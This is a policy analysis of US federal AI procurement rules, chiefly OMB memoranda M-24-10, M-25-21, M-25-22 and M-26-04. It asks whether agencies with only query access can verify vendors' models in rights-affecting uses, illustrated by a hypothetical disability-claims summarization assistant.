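# Can US federal agencies verify how vendors' AI models behave when the AI affects people's rights?

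## How federal agencies buy AI, and which rules apply

Federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in work that directly affects people, such as sorting benefit claims, screening job applicants and flagging suspected fraud. Since 2024 the White House has required agencies to test and monitor such AI, and to stop using it if it falls short. But private companies own most of the strongest models (the trained programs at the core of AI products), and an agency can usually only send a model questions and read its answers. It is unclear whether an agency can show what the rules require with so little access.

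### The budget office and its memoranda

The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President. OMB reports directly to the President and, according to the Federal Privacy Council, helps departments and agencies run their programs and carry out the President's priorities. It issues memoranda, which a government handbook page, *OMB memoranda*, describes as instructions to agencies on a management priority or on a duty that Congress has created. Some memoranda have expiry dates, and OMB has rescinded others.

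The AI memoranda rest on two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act directed it to bring AI contracts into line with that guidance. Agencies therefore cannot treat the memoranda as mere advice, at least where OMB writes "must". (Where it writes "should" or "are encouraged to", it is recommending, and every one of these memoranda mixes the two.)

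OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, now governs how agencies use AI. In a footnote, OMB limits the memorandum to agencies' own use of AI and states that it creates no rights or duties for the public. Someone who loses a benefit because of a badly tested model would therefore need another law to sue under, such as one on privacy or discrimination. OMB checks compliance itself, by requiring agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036 and to report on their high-impact systems when it asks. The memoranda do not bind vendors, so a company that sells AI to the government owes the agency only what their contract and ordinary law require.

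### From M-24-10 to M-26-04

OMB's current series of memoranda on AI began with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), issued on 28 March 2024 under President Biden. It introduced "minimum practices", such as testing, impact assessment and monitoring, for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. AI was rights-impacting if it significantly affected civil rights, liberties, privacy or access to services, and safety-impacting if it could affect people's safety. M-24-10 offered only recommendations on purchasing. M-24-18, dated 24 September 2024, required agencies to bring their contracts for both kinds of AI into compliance by 1 December.

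President Trump signed a new executive order on AI in January 2025, and OMB replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, and the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), or M-25-22, replaced M-24-18. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, and blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

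The substance changed less than that suggests. Caitlin Andrews, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that much of the new guidance closely resembled the old. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Andrews that agencies could refine their existing work and had no reason to discard it. OMB did merge the two risk categories into one, high-impact AI, which Anex-Ries expected to be easier for agencies because they now make only one determination. OMB also dropped the earlier emphasis on algorithmic bias, although M-25-21 still tells agencies to describe how they will mitigate unlawful discrimination.

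The two 2025 memoranda take effect on different schedules. OMB gave agencies one year, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI, whether new or already in use. M-25-22 applies only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo's date, and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to extend them. An agency can therefore be required to run a full set of tests on a system whose older contract doesn't commit the vendor to helping with them.

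In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts. The order requires LLMs that agencies buy to be truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral. OMB implemented it on 11 December 2025 with a third memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04. The memorandum contains OMB's fullest account of how models reach agencies and what a buyer can ask about them, though its subject is not people's rights. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

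M-26-04 appears to be OMB's latest memorandum on AI. As of late June 2026, the White House list of memoranda had eleven later entries, none with AI in the title. The closest in subject cover software security, oversight of federal technology and the purchase of commercial products. No news of a successor had emerged by early December 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, described a Defense Department memorandum of 20 October that gives contracting staff templates for carrying out M-26-04 and calls compliance mandatory.

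The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, also wrote AI-specific contract language, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The language includes changes that industry groups had asked for, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

### What the memoranda leave out

M-25-21 applies to nearly the whole executive branch, including the military departments and the independent regulators. The large exception is national security systems, which fall outside all three current memoranda. The legal definition roughly covers systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. OMB explains that other policy governs these systems. That policy includes a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to guard frontier models,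 the most capable general-purpose ones, from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Intelligence agencies also have their own exemption, whatever system they use. M-25-22 does not apply to them, and OMB encourages but does not require them to carry out the minimum practices in M-25-21. The Defense Department as a whole has no such exemption. For example, an Army office that uses AI on an ordinary administrative system to screen civilian job applicants has to follow M-25-21.

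M-25-21 also doesn't cover basic research or the examination of another party's AI for enforcement purposes. For example, OMB says the memorandum doesn't apply when an agency evaluates an AI tool to see whether the tool breaks the law, but does apply if the agency uses the same tool to investigate another target.

Even for a covered agency, the minimum practices apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision, but an agency can document why a particular tool's output is not. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, considered AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely to fall outside the high-impact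 category, Madison Alder reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Two agencies could therefore use the same hiring software and only one would have to run the required tests, because only one considers the output a principal basis for its decisions.

### How a model reaches an agency

The developer is the company that trains a model, and the vendor is the company that sells the product to the agency. They are often different companies. In M-24-18, OMB described a market of data collectors and labelers, model developers, infrastructure providers, system integrators and AI service providers, any of which may be involved between a model's training and its use by a caseworker.

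When an agency contracts directly with the developer, it can question the people who trained the model. Often, though, it buys through a reseller, which can forward the developer's documents but can't add to them because it did not train the model. If the agency wants to know what data went into training, or wants a fault corrected, the reseller has to ask the developer. OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that the answer will depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate through the reseller.

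An integrator builds a system for the agency around another company's model. It may add a system prompt (standing instructions that users never see), filters that block some outputs, or fine-tuning (extra training on new examples). All of these can change how the model behaves, and the developer's published test results then describe a different system from the one the agency's staff use. The developer may not know what the integrator added. OMB lists such modifications among the things an agency may ask a vendor to disclose, but it does not require agencies to ask.

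The model can be harder still to see when it arrives inside a larger product. An agency that buys case-management software may get a summarizing feature along with it, driven by a model that neither the sales material nor the contract identifies. The memoranda treat this situation unevenly:

- M-25-22, on purchasing, exempts any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. The Executive Office of the President tells agencies to ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that suggests spellings would likely be exempt. One that people buy mainly for its AI would likely not be.
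- M-26-04 requires agencies to request information about an LLM even when it comes as part of other software.
- The scope section of M-25-21, on use, has no exception for common products. On its face, an agency that let an embedded feature drive high-impact decisions would still owe the tests, even if its purchase had escaped the purchasing rules.

M-25-22 does not govern AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative, for instance to draft a report the agency has ordered. Agencies may still ask bidders to disclose such use.

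Current purchasing policy probably makes the longer routes more common. ExecutiveGov reported that OMB, in an April 2026 memorandum on commercial products, told agencies to prioritize commercial solutions and to account for their non-commercial contracts. A product made for the general market comes with its model already chosen and its documentation already written, and an agency that is one of thousands of customers has limited means of changing either. If the agency buys the product from an integrator, which gets the model from a cloud platform, which gets it from the developer, a question about training data has to pass through two companies before it reaches the developer. Each of those companies may have commercial reasons not to pass it on.

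### Query access and inspection access

What an agency can verify depends heavily on the kind of access it has. An agency with query access can send inputs to a model and read the outputs. Inspection access lets it examine the model's weights (the numerical parameters that help determine its outputs), code or training data, or the developer's internal records.

A benefits agency might use a model to summarize disability claims. With query access, its staff could submit several hundred old claims and count how many summaries omit an important medical finding. They could then resubmit the claims with only the claimant's age changed and see whether the summaries differ. With inspection access, they could also search the training data for case files that reflect a practice the agency has since abandoned. If they held the weights, they could run the model on the agency's own machines and know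 that nobody had altered it since the last test.

In M-25-21, OMB assumes that many agencies will not have inspection access. An agency that lacks the source code, models or data must test by other means, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results. The second method tells the agency less than querying does, because it sees only what the vendor reports.

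In M-26-04, OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. If a model has a free, open-source license, an agency can often download the weights and study them without asking anyone, but it usually still can't get the training data.

### What there is to verify

"Verifying a model" can mean several different tasks, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another.

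Vendors usually describe their models in a system card, a developer's published account of a model's training, risks, safeguards and test results, or in the related model card or data card. In M-26-04, OMB requires agencies to request these documents when they buy an LLM, and notes that few vendors produce all three. Receiving the documents does not verify their claims. The benefits agency could perhaps repeat a published accuracy test by querying the model, but without seeing the records, it would have to trust the developer's statement about which data it left out of training.

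Even if every statement on the card is true, the card doesn't show how the model will behave in the agency's own use. The developer tested the model on its own questions. It did not test it with the agency's scanned medical forms, the integrator's system prompt, or caseworkers who read forty summaries in a day. M-25-21 therefore calls for testing before deployment that reflects expected real-world outcomes. With query access, the agency can do much of this testing itself, because it has the forms and caseworkers that the vendor lacks.

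A vendor that hosts a model can replace it, retrain it or adjust its filters without changing the product's name or screen. OMB calls a change a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. In M-25-21, OMB requires monitoring that can detect changes after deployment, and in a footnote to M-26-04 it suggests that agencies consider making vendors update their disclosures when they add new AI features. If the vendor gives no notice of a change, the benefits agency can detect it only by resubmitting old claims and comparing the new summaries with the ones it kept.

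## What the minimum practices require an agency to show

The minimum practices are in section 4 of M-25-21's appendix. An agency has to follow them only for high-impact AI, so it must first decide whether each use of AI is high-impact. If one office uses a model to draft press releases and another uses the same model to recommend benefit denials, probably only the second office has to run tests.

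### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

An AI use meets the definition when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal or other significant effect on one of the interests OMB lists. These include civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to jobs, housing, credit and critical government services; and human health and safety.

OMB also presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, biometric identification by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country, and decisions on federal benefits. Read literally, though, the presumption covers a listed use only when the AI "serves as a principal basis" for the agency's decision, which is usually the point in dispute. Both memoranda put "principal basis" in the definition itself, but M-24-10 had a lower threshold for the presumption, applying it whenever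 AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome.

An agency that thinks a listed use is not high-impact must record its reasons. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate" official writes the determination and notifies the Chief AI Officer, whom each agency must name to promote and oversee its use of AI. The Chief AI Officer sends the determination to OMB if asked. M-24-10 was stricter because it allowed only the Chief AI Officer to make the determination, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context, and required a report to OMB within 30 days.

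M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and its justification, but OMB's reporting instructions do little to ensure this. The *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) covered determinations, extensions and waivers, but the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a procedure only for waivers. Its form for the annual inventory of AI uses has a multiple-choice field for whether a use is high-impact, but no field for the reason. A member of the public could easily learn that an agency doesn't consider a benefits tool high-impact without learning why.

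### The disability-claims assistant

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI assistant for its disability examiners from a reseller, and another company developed the model. The assistant condenses a claimant's file, which may contain hundreds of pages of medical records and forms, into a two-page summary with a suggested outcome: approve, deny or request more evidence. An examiner then decides the claim. The agency has only query access to the model.

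A denial clearly affects claimants because it cuts off access to a government benefit, and OMB's presumed list includes decisions on benefit claims. It is harder to tell whether the assistant's output is a principal basis for the examiner's decision.

OMB does not define "principal basis", but it writes "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so the output need not be the only important ground for the decision. OMB also says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But it accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of the process in a high-impact category without its output being a principal basis for anything.

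The most detailed official reading of "principal basis" concerns hiring and comes from Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, told agencies to identify what "in fact supplies the justification" for a decision. An AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting it. It is a principal basis if officials in practice approve outputs without reviewing the underlying record, whatever the written procedure says. OPM developed this reading in consultation with OMB, but it is not an OMB determination and doesn't bind an agency deciding benefit claims.

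Kupor added conditions for AI that summarizes applicants' documents. The output must identify the documents it is based on, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must also establish the tool's accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, paying particular attention to decisions that would remove someone from consideration. An agency that wants to avoid the testing requirement on this ground therefore still has to do some testing.

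Two examiners at the benefits agency could have the same software and the same instructions but work differently. One reads the medical records, using the summary to navigate them, and writes reasons that cite the doctors' reports. The other reads the summary, looks at the suggested denial and clicks "accept", forty times a day. On Kupor's test, only the second examiner's way of working would make the assistant high-impact.

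To find out which examiner is more typical, the agency could log how often examiners open the source documents, compare their written reasons with the assistant's text, and count how often they depart from its suggestions. Under Kupor's memo, an official's rationale that merely restates the AI's is a sign that the AI supplied the justification. But an agency buys an assistant like this largely so that examiners don't have to read whole files. The more reading it saves them, the harder it is to show that they reached their decisions independently, so the agency should probably treat the assistant as high-impact.

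Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that agencies have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it doesn't directly make the decision, even though it can strongly affect the outcome. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with OMB's statement about human oversight. In hiring, by contrast, agencies had been "overly cautious" in interpreting the standard, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*.

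### The seven practices

If the benefits agency accepts that the assistant is high-impact, OMB requires seven practices. The agency would have to produce roughly the following:

1. **Pre-deployment testing.** Test results, a plan for reducing the risks, and an account of the expected benefits.
2. **Impact assessment.** A document in seven parts, complete before deployment and updated periodically afterwards.
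3. **Ongoing monitoring.** A program of tests and human reviews that can detect harm to performance, security, privacy or civil rights. It must also be able to detect changes to the assistant or to the claims that the agency feeds into it.
4. **Training.** Periodic training for examiners on this particular assistant and how their office uses it. A general course on AI would not be enough.
5. **Human oversight.** Arrangements for people to intervene and to answer for the results, with a fail-safe that limits serious harm. The agency might, for example, set up the software so that no denial goes out until an examiner has signed it.
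6. **Appeals.** A timely human review for claimants, and a chance to contest a negative decision. The agency can extend the appeals process it already has.
7. **Feedback.** A way for examiners and the public to comment on the assistant, and some evidence that the agency uses the comments.

OMB qualifies several of these duties. Agencies must run the monitoring tests "where feasible", provide the fail-safe "when practicable", and offer the appeals "when appropriate". OMB also reminds agencies to keep their efforts proportionate to the expected risk. The duties to test before deployment and to complete an impact assessment have no such qualifier of their own, and they depend most on what the vendor will disclose.

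### Testing without access to the model

OMB requires pre-deployment tests and risk mitigation plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". Agencies that can't inspect the model "must use alternative test methodologies". OMB's two examples are querying the service and having the vendor run the agency's test data.

An agency therefore can't skip testing because it lacks access. But OMB does not specify how many claims to test, which errors to count, or what score is good enough. And because OMB joins its two examples with "or", either one satisfies the text. An agency that sends the vendor a batch of old claims and gets back a results sheet has complied as fully as one that spends three months querying the assistant directly.

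The two methods differ greatly as checks on the vendor. Suppose the benefits agency picks 500 closed claims for which senior examiners have already listed every important medical finding. If the agency does the querying, its staff submit the files to the same product that examiners will use, keep all 500 summaries, and count the omissions. They can read the failed summaries to see whether the omissions cluster, perhaps in psychiatric claims or in files with handwritten notes. If a result looks odd, they can resubmit the file the same afternoon. The vendor doesn't choose the files or grade the answers.

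Suppose instead that the agency sends the 500 files to the reseller, and a report comes back that 96% of the summaries were complete. The agency now knows that 20 summaries failed, by somebody else's count. It doesn't know which 20, and it has to take several other things on trust:

- The vendor tested the version that the agency will receive, with the same system prompt and filters.
- It reported its only run, not the best of several.
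- It counted omissions the way the agency's examiners would.
- Nobody corrected the summaries by hand or left out files that the system couldn't process.

The results could mislead the agency even if everyone were honest. Engineers might test their newest version because it is the one they have running. They might exclude badly scanned files as invalid inputs, even though the assistant does worst on those files. And since the agency bought through a reseller, the people who answer its questions may not have run the test.

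A vendor-run test can still be useful before purchase, when the agency has no account on the service and wants to compare bidders. But it means the vendor has the test data. In its purchasing advice, OMB encourages agencies to make sure developers and vendors are not training their systems directly on test data. A model trained that way can look accurate in tests and do worse in real use.

The benefits agency could improve the test by withholding its examiners' lists of findings from the vendor and asking for all 500 raw summaries instead of a score. Once it had access to the live service, it could resubmit a random sample of the files and check whether the new summaries were about as good as the vendor's. The agency would then be doing much of the testing itself, and the testing rule does not require any of these steps.

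### The impact assessment

The agency brings its evidence together in the impact assessment. OMB requires the document to address at least seven matters:

1. **Purpose and expected benefit**, supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and compared with the agency's existing process. The benefits agency might compare decision times and error rates with and without the assistant.
2. **Data and model capability.** The agency must summarize the data used in the AI's design, development, training, testing and operation, describe how that data was collected and prepared, and judge its fitness for the purpose. Where relevant, it must describe any information about legally protected classes.
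3. **Potential impacts** on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigation. The agency must consider the effects of not using the AI as well.
4. **Reassessment**, with a schedule and a procedure for testing again after a significant modification.
5. **Costs** and expected savings.
6. **Independent review**, by someone inside the agency who had no part in developing the system.
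7. **Risk acceptance**, with the signature of the person accepting the risk.

The benefits agency could write most of this from its own records and tests, but not the summary of the training data. OMB's 2024 memo, M-24-10, required an agency that could not get the data after a reasonable effort to obtain enough descriptive information from the vendor to fill the gap. The agency also had to document where the data came from and how representative it was. M-25-21 omits the fallback and requires less detail. Read strictly, it requires the agency to summarize data it has never seen. In practice, the agency will probably paraphrase whatever the reseller forwards without checking it.

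The independent review also gives less assurance than its name suggests. The rule stops an agency's programmers from reviewing software they built themselves, but nobody at the benefits agency developed the assistant. Read literally, the rule lets almost anyone there review it, including the manager who chose it and promised that it would reduce the backlog. A sensible Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for setting up the review process, would choose someone other than that manager.

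The reviewer identifies concerns or gaps in the assessment. The agency must include any comments in the document and show them to the person who will accept the risk. OMB doesn't require the reviewer to repeat any tests, and it gives the reviewer no power to block deployment.

OMB wants officials to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the outcome of the work. For the assistant, that might be the head of disability claims. An official who has to answer for wrongful denials has a reason to read the assessment closely, but the same official also has to answer for the backlog. Because OMB sets no standard for the assistant to meet, the signature shows only that a particular person accepted the risk.

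### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Even for a use that it accepts is high-impact, an agency may not have to carry out every practice.

OMB exempts pilot programs of limited scale and duration if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and the agency tracks the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable". OMB does not set a maximum number of months or people for a pilot. The benefits agency could therefore run the assistant in one regional office for six months, and several thousand claimants might receive real decisions before anyone completed an impact assessment.

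This exemption is new, as Clara Langevin noted in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists comparison of the two memoranda. M-24-10 excused agencies from the practices when they were evaluating a product they might buy or testing one under controlled conditions. It encouraged pilots with strong safeguards as a last stage of testing, but did not exempt them.

The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system, and can't delegate that power. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's rights or safety, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year.

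A vendor's refusal to cooperate does not by itself justify a waiver. The benefits agency would also have to argue, for example, that its examiners could not keep up with claims without the assistant. That argument gets easier to make once the office depends on the product.

The 2025 waiver standard gives the same two grounds as M-24-10, in the same words, so the wording doesn't support Langevin's description of it as broader and more permissive. OMB removed another form of relief, an extension of up to a year that agencies could request in 2024. Agencies seem to have rarely used waivers so far, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

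If a high-impact use does not comply with the practices, OMB requires the agency to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The benefits agency could keep the rest of its claims software and switch off only the assistant. The 365-day period for documenting the practices ended on 3 April 2026. An agency that buys the assistant today has to test it and finish the impact assessment before deployment.

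The agency meets this duty by carrying out the practices, even if the assistant does badly in testing. If a properly run test shows that the assistant leaves an important medical finding out of one summary in ten, the agency has still done the required testing. OMB addresses poor performance in the memorandum's opening pages, where it requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and to stop using AI if proper risk mitigation is not possible. OMB leaves each agency to decide what level is appropriate. Unless the benefits agency writes down before the test what rate of omissions would rule the assistant out, it can justify accepting almost any result.

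OMB might not notice. Agencies must be ready to report their documentation when OMB asks, but they routinely report little. The 2025 inventory form has nine fields on risk management, seven of them multiple-choice. An agency can use one field to report that it has conducted pre-deployment testing, but none is for the results. The fields apply only to fully deployed high-impact uses, so an agency can skip them for a pilot. Section 4 of M-25-21 does not require an agency to publish its test results or impact assessment.

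### What OMB kept and dropped from M-24-10

OMB kept the rule on testing without access to the model almost word for word, but it made much larger changes to what agencies must find out about discrimination and what they must tell the people affected.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world testing | Test whether the AI will work in its intended setting, under conditions close to real use. Agencies should not use AI whose tests fail to demonstrate its benefits and sufficient control of its risks. | Test before deployment and plan mitigation, reflecting expected real-world outcomes. | Loosened |
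| Independent evaluation | The Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or a suitable testing office checks that the AI works as intended and that benefits outweigh risks. | Someone inside the agency reviews the impact assessment for concerns and gaps. | Loosened |
| Discrimination | Measure disparities between demographic groups, mitigate harmful ones, and stop using the AI for decisions if mitigation is inadequate. | Describe planned mitigation of impacts such as unlawful discrimination, and monitor for possible violations of civil rights law. | Mostly dropped |
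| Notice | Inform the public, the people who interact with the AI, and anyone who receives an adverse decision because of it. | No equivalent practice. | Dropped |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection. | Only in pilots, when possible. | Mostly dropped |
| Termination | Stop using noncompliant AI, and AI whose risks remain unacceptable after mitigation. | Stop using noncompliant AI, and AI whose risks the agency cannot properly mitigate. | Largely kept |

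The 2024 testing rule gave the benefits agency a reason to set a pass mark, because it linked the results to the decision to deploy. It also required a human review at least once a year and after every significant modification, with new real-world testing each time. M-25-21 still requires ongoing monitoring, so Langevin slightly overstates the change by describing it as a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment. But the agency can now choose how often to repeat its tests, and it could leave a long gap while the vendor updated the model.

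On discrimination, M-24-10 would have required the agency to check whether the assistant's summaries were less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. The agency would also have had to consider whether the model could use other details, such as a claimant's address, as a stand-in for race. The agency could run the first check by itself with only query access to the model, its own closed claims and some demographic information about the claimants. It would not need the model's weights or training data. OMB dropped this requirement, but the discrimination laws still apply, and the agency may still choose to run the check.

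Notifying claimants is fair to them, and it also helps the agency verify the AI. Under M-24-10, a claimant who lost benefits because of the AI would normally have received notice and a way to contact the agency. M-25-21 preserves the appeal, but it doesn't require the agency to tell the claimant that an assistant summarized the file. Claimants know their own medical histories, so one who saw the summary could point out an omission that the agency's sampling had missed, such as a specialist's report. But few claimants will ask to see the summary if they don't know it exists.

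In 2024, OMB also told agencies to train staff against automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated system's suggestions and overlook contrary information. The examiner who accepts forty suggestions a day is a fair example of the risk. M-25-21 dropped that warning, though it requires training on how to interpret and act on the system's output.

The 2025 impact assessment adds some elements, including a cost analysis and a signed acceptance of risk. M-24-10 did not require a signature, but it advised agencies not to use AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. M-25-21 states no threshold and leaves that judgment to the official who signs.

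The two memoranda match most closely on the duty to stop using noncompliant AI, although M-25-21 has looser arrangements for carrying it out. M-24-10 made Chief AI Officers responsible, with other officials, for establishing controls to keep noncompliant AI out of use. M-25-21 makes them responsible for overseeing compliance and tracking high-impact uses centrally, but does not mention such controls. If the assistant's impact assessment went out of date, a Chief AI Officer with a central list might notice, but the software would keep producing summaries until somebody told the claims office to switch it off.

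## The view that testing a system in its own use is enough

The most optimistic view is that query access is enough to meet these requirements. The benefits agency needs to know how well its assistant summarizes disability files, and it can find out by running files through it. The vendor's documents cover most of what the agency can't observe. The agency would learn little more from the model's weights, and demanding them would mainly deter companies from selling to the government.

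OMB's memoranda imply parts of this argument. Trade associations and companies made other parts in 2026, when GSA asked for comments on two drafts of its AI contract clause. Their comments were mostly about who should bear which duties and costs, so they support the view without setting it out in full.

### The duty concerns a use

The minimum practices apply to particular uses of AI. In M-25-21, OMB judges risk by the AI's "intended use" and applies the memorandum only to the functions of an information system that rely on AI. OMB also considers use in M-26-04, although that memorandum concerns the general character of models. For example, OMB expects truthfulness to matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

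Testing a system only in its own use makes the agency's task much smaller. Nobody could list everything that a general-purpose model might do, but the disability assistant has one job and one kind of input, so the benefits agency can ignore whether the underlying model gives bad tax advice.

Industry groups also treat test results as specific to a use. The first GSA draft would have let agencies use AI for any lawful government purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), objected that agencies could then use a system in settings it wasn't designed or tested for. The Business Software Alliance, in its *Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026), argued that records of a system's activity should let the government audit "the contracted use case" and need not explain the model in general. The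 alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, added that contractors often can't see what an agency does with a model. The alliance was arguing for less paperwork from contractors, but this point also suggests that the agency is best placed to do the testing.

### The agency can observe behavior in that use

The assistant affects a claim through the summary and suggested outcome that the examiner reads. A flaw in the model that changes neither can hardly change the decision. The agency can therefore look for the errors that matter by checking outputs against its closed claims.

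*AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and internet policy agency, gives this premise some support. NTIA concluded that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to determine whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory results. Commenters told NTIA that judging how much harm people could do by misusing a large language model may take much more access. A defender of use-specific testing can accept both points, because the benefits agency isn't trying to find out whether criminals could misuse the model.

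OMB expects agencies to do this kind of testing. Its purchasing memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires agencies, "to the greatest extent practicable", to test the systems that bidders offer. Contracts must then let the agency evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every quarter. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in practice, and the vendor should not have access to it. OMB also strongly encourages performance-based contracts, in which the agency specifies the results it wants and measures whether it gets them. An agency that buys this way has less need to know how the vendor produces the results.

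One difficulty is that the system may change after the test. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, argued in its *Public Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) that advance notice of changes would not help much. It said that people and automated tools may make hundreds or thousands of changes to a system every day, and that a contracting officer who doesn't know how the system is built could learn little from reports of them. ACT wanted GSA to narrow the duty to report changes, but its argument is also a reason to monitor outputs, since rerunning old claims can show that the system has got worse even if no one knows which change caused it.

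### Vendor documents cover the rest

Some of what the agency must report doesn't show up in outputs, such as where the training data came from, so here the view relies on documents. M-26-04 requires agencies to request model, system or data cards, the developer's acceptable use policy, user guides, and a way to send the vendor feedback. If the planned use calls for more, an agency can also ask about the vendor's bias tests and content filters. OMB wants agencies to get enough information to assess "a vendor's risk management actions". By that standard, the agency can review how the vendor looked for problems and what it did about them, without examining the model itself.

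In M-25-22, OMB takes the same approach to high-impact uses, advising agencies to require enough descriptive information from vendors to complete the impact assessment.

Integrators say they can supply only part of this. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), explained that a company building on someone else's model has no access to the model's architecture, its training data or the developer's internal testing methods. It can document its own prompts, check the component that retrieves documents for the model, and sample the outputs. This suggests that, for the disability assistant, the developer would describe the model, the integrator would describe what it added, and the agency would test the finished product.

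The coalition also asked GSA to let contractors rely on documents that developers already publish, such as security certifications and terms of service. It said the major developers sell on standard terms and don't write separate assurances for each customer's contract. But the certifications it listed mainly concern information security. They could help the benefits agency judge whether claimants' records are safe with the vendor, but not how often the assistant leaves out a diagnosis.

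### Weights would tell most buyers little

A large model's weights are billions of numbers, and a claims office can't tell by reading them whether the assistant neglects psychiatric evidence. If the agency had the weights, it would probably run the model on its own computers and submit test files. It can already submit those files through the vendor's service, without paying for hardware or guarding the weights against theft.

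OMB's memorandum M-26-04 advises against compelling vendors to disclose model weights. This implies, though OMB doesn't say so explicitly, that agencies can usually establish compliance with the memorandum without the weights. The Business Software Alliance argued more broadly that the government doesn't need a vendor's proprietary reasoning or model mechanics to investigate and troubleshoot its own use of a service.

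Some of the same companies have praised open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because outsiders can inspect them. In July 2026, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter urging the government to protect such models. They warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, according to K. Sophie Will's 2026 FedScoop article, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. These positions are compatible if inspection mostly helps researchers and specialist engineers. The premise is only that most buyers would learn little from the weights, which leaves open what an expert could learn for them.

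### Demanding more would drive sellers away

An agency that insists on inspection could end up with a worse product or none if vendors refuse to sell on the government's terms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicted that GSA's first draft would push agencies toward special government versions of AI products, which would cost more and might be less capable. It objected in particular to extensive documentation of how a system makes decisions and to audits against secret government benchmarks. Will reported that companies were warning they might seek government business outside GSA.

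These groups had an interest in lighter terms, and they were predicting how their own members would behave. They gave four main reasons.

**Trade secrets.** The Business Software Alliance feared that GSA's logging rules would expose how a product reasons and how it routes requests between models. The coalition was more concerned that the government could end up owning a contractor's reference material or methods if an output drew on them. GSA's June draft had already added an exception for trade secrets to the documentation duties, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

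The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that "neutral, nonpartisan" had no objective, testable meaning, so contracting officers would apply it inconsistently. ACT pointed out that every developer chooses its training data deliberately, so a ban on embedding ideological judgments through data selection could cover almost any model. Both complaints concern the neutrality principles in the July 2025 executive order. They apply much less to a test of the disability assistant, because the agency can define an omitted medical finding fairly precisely.

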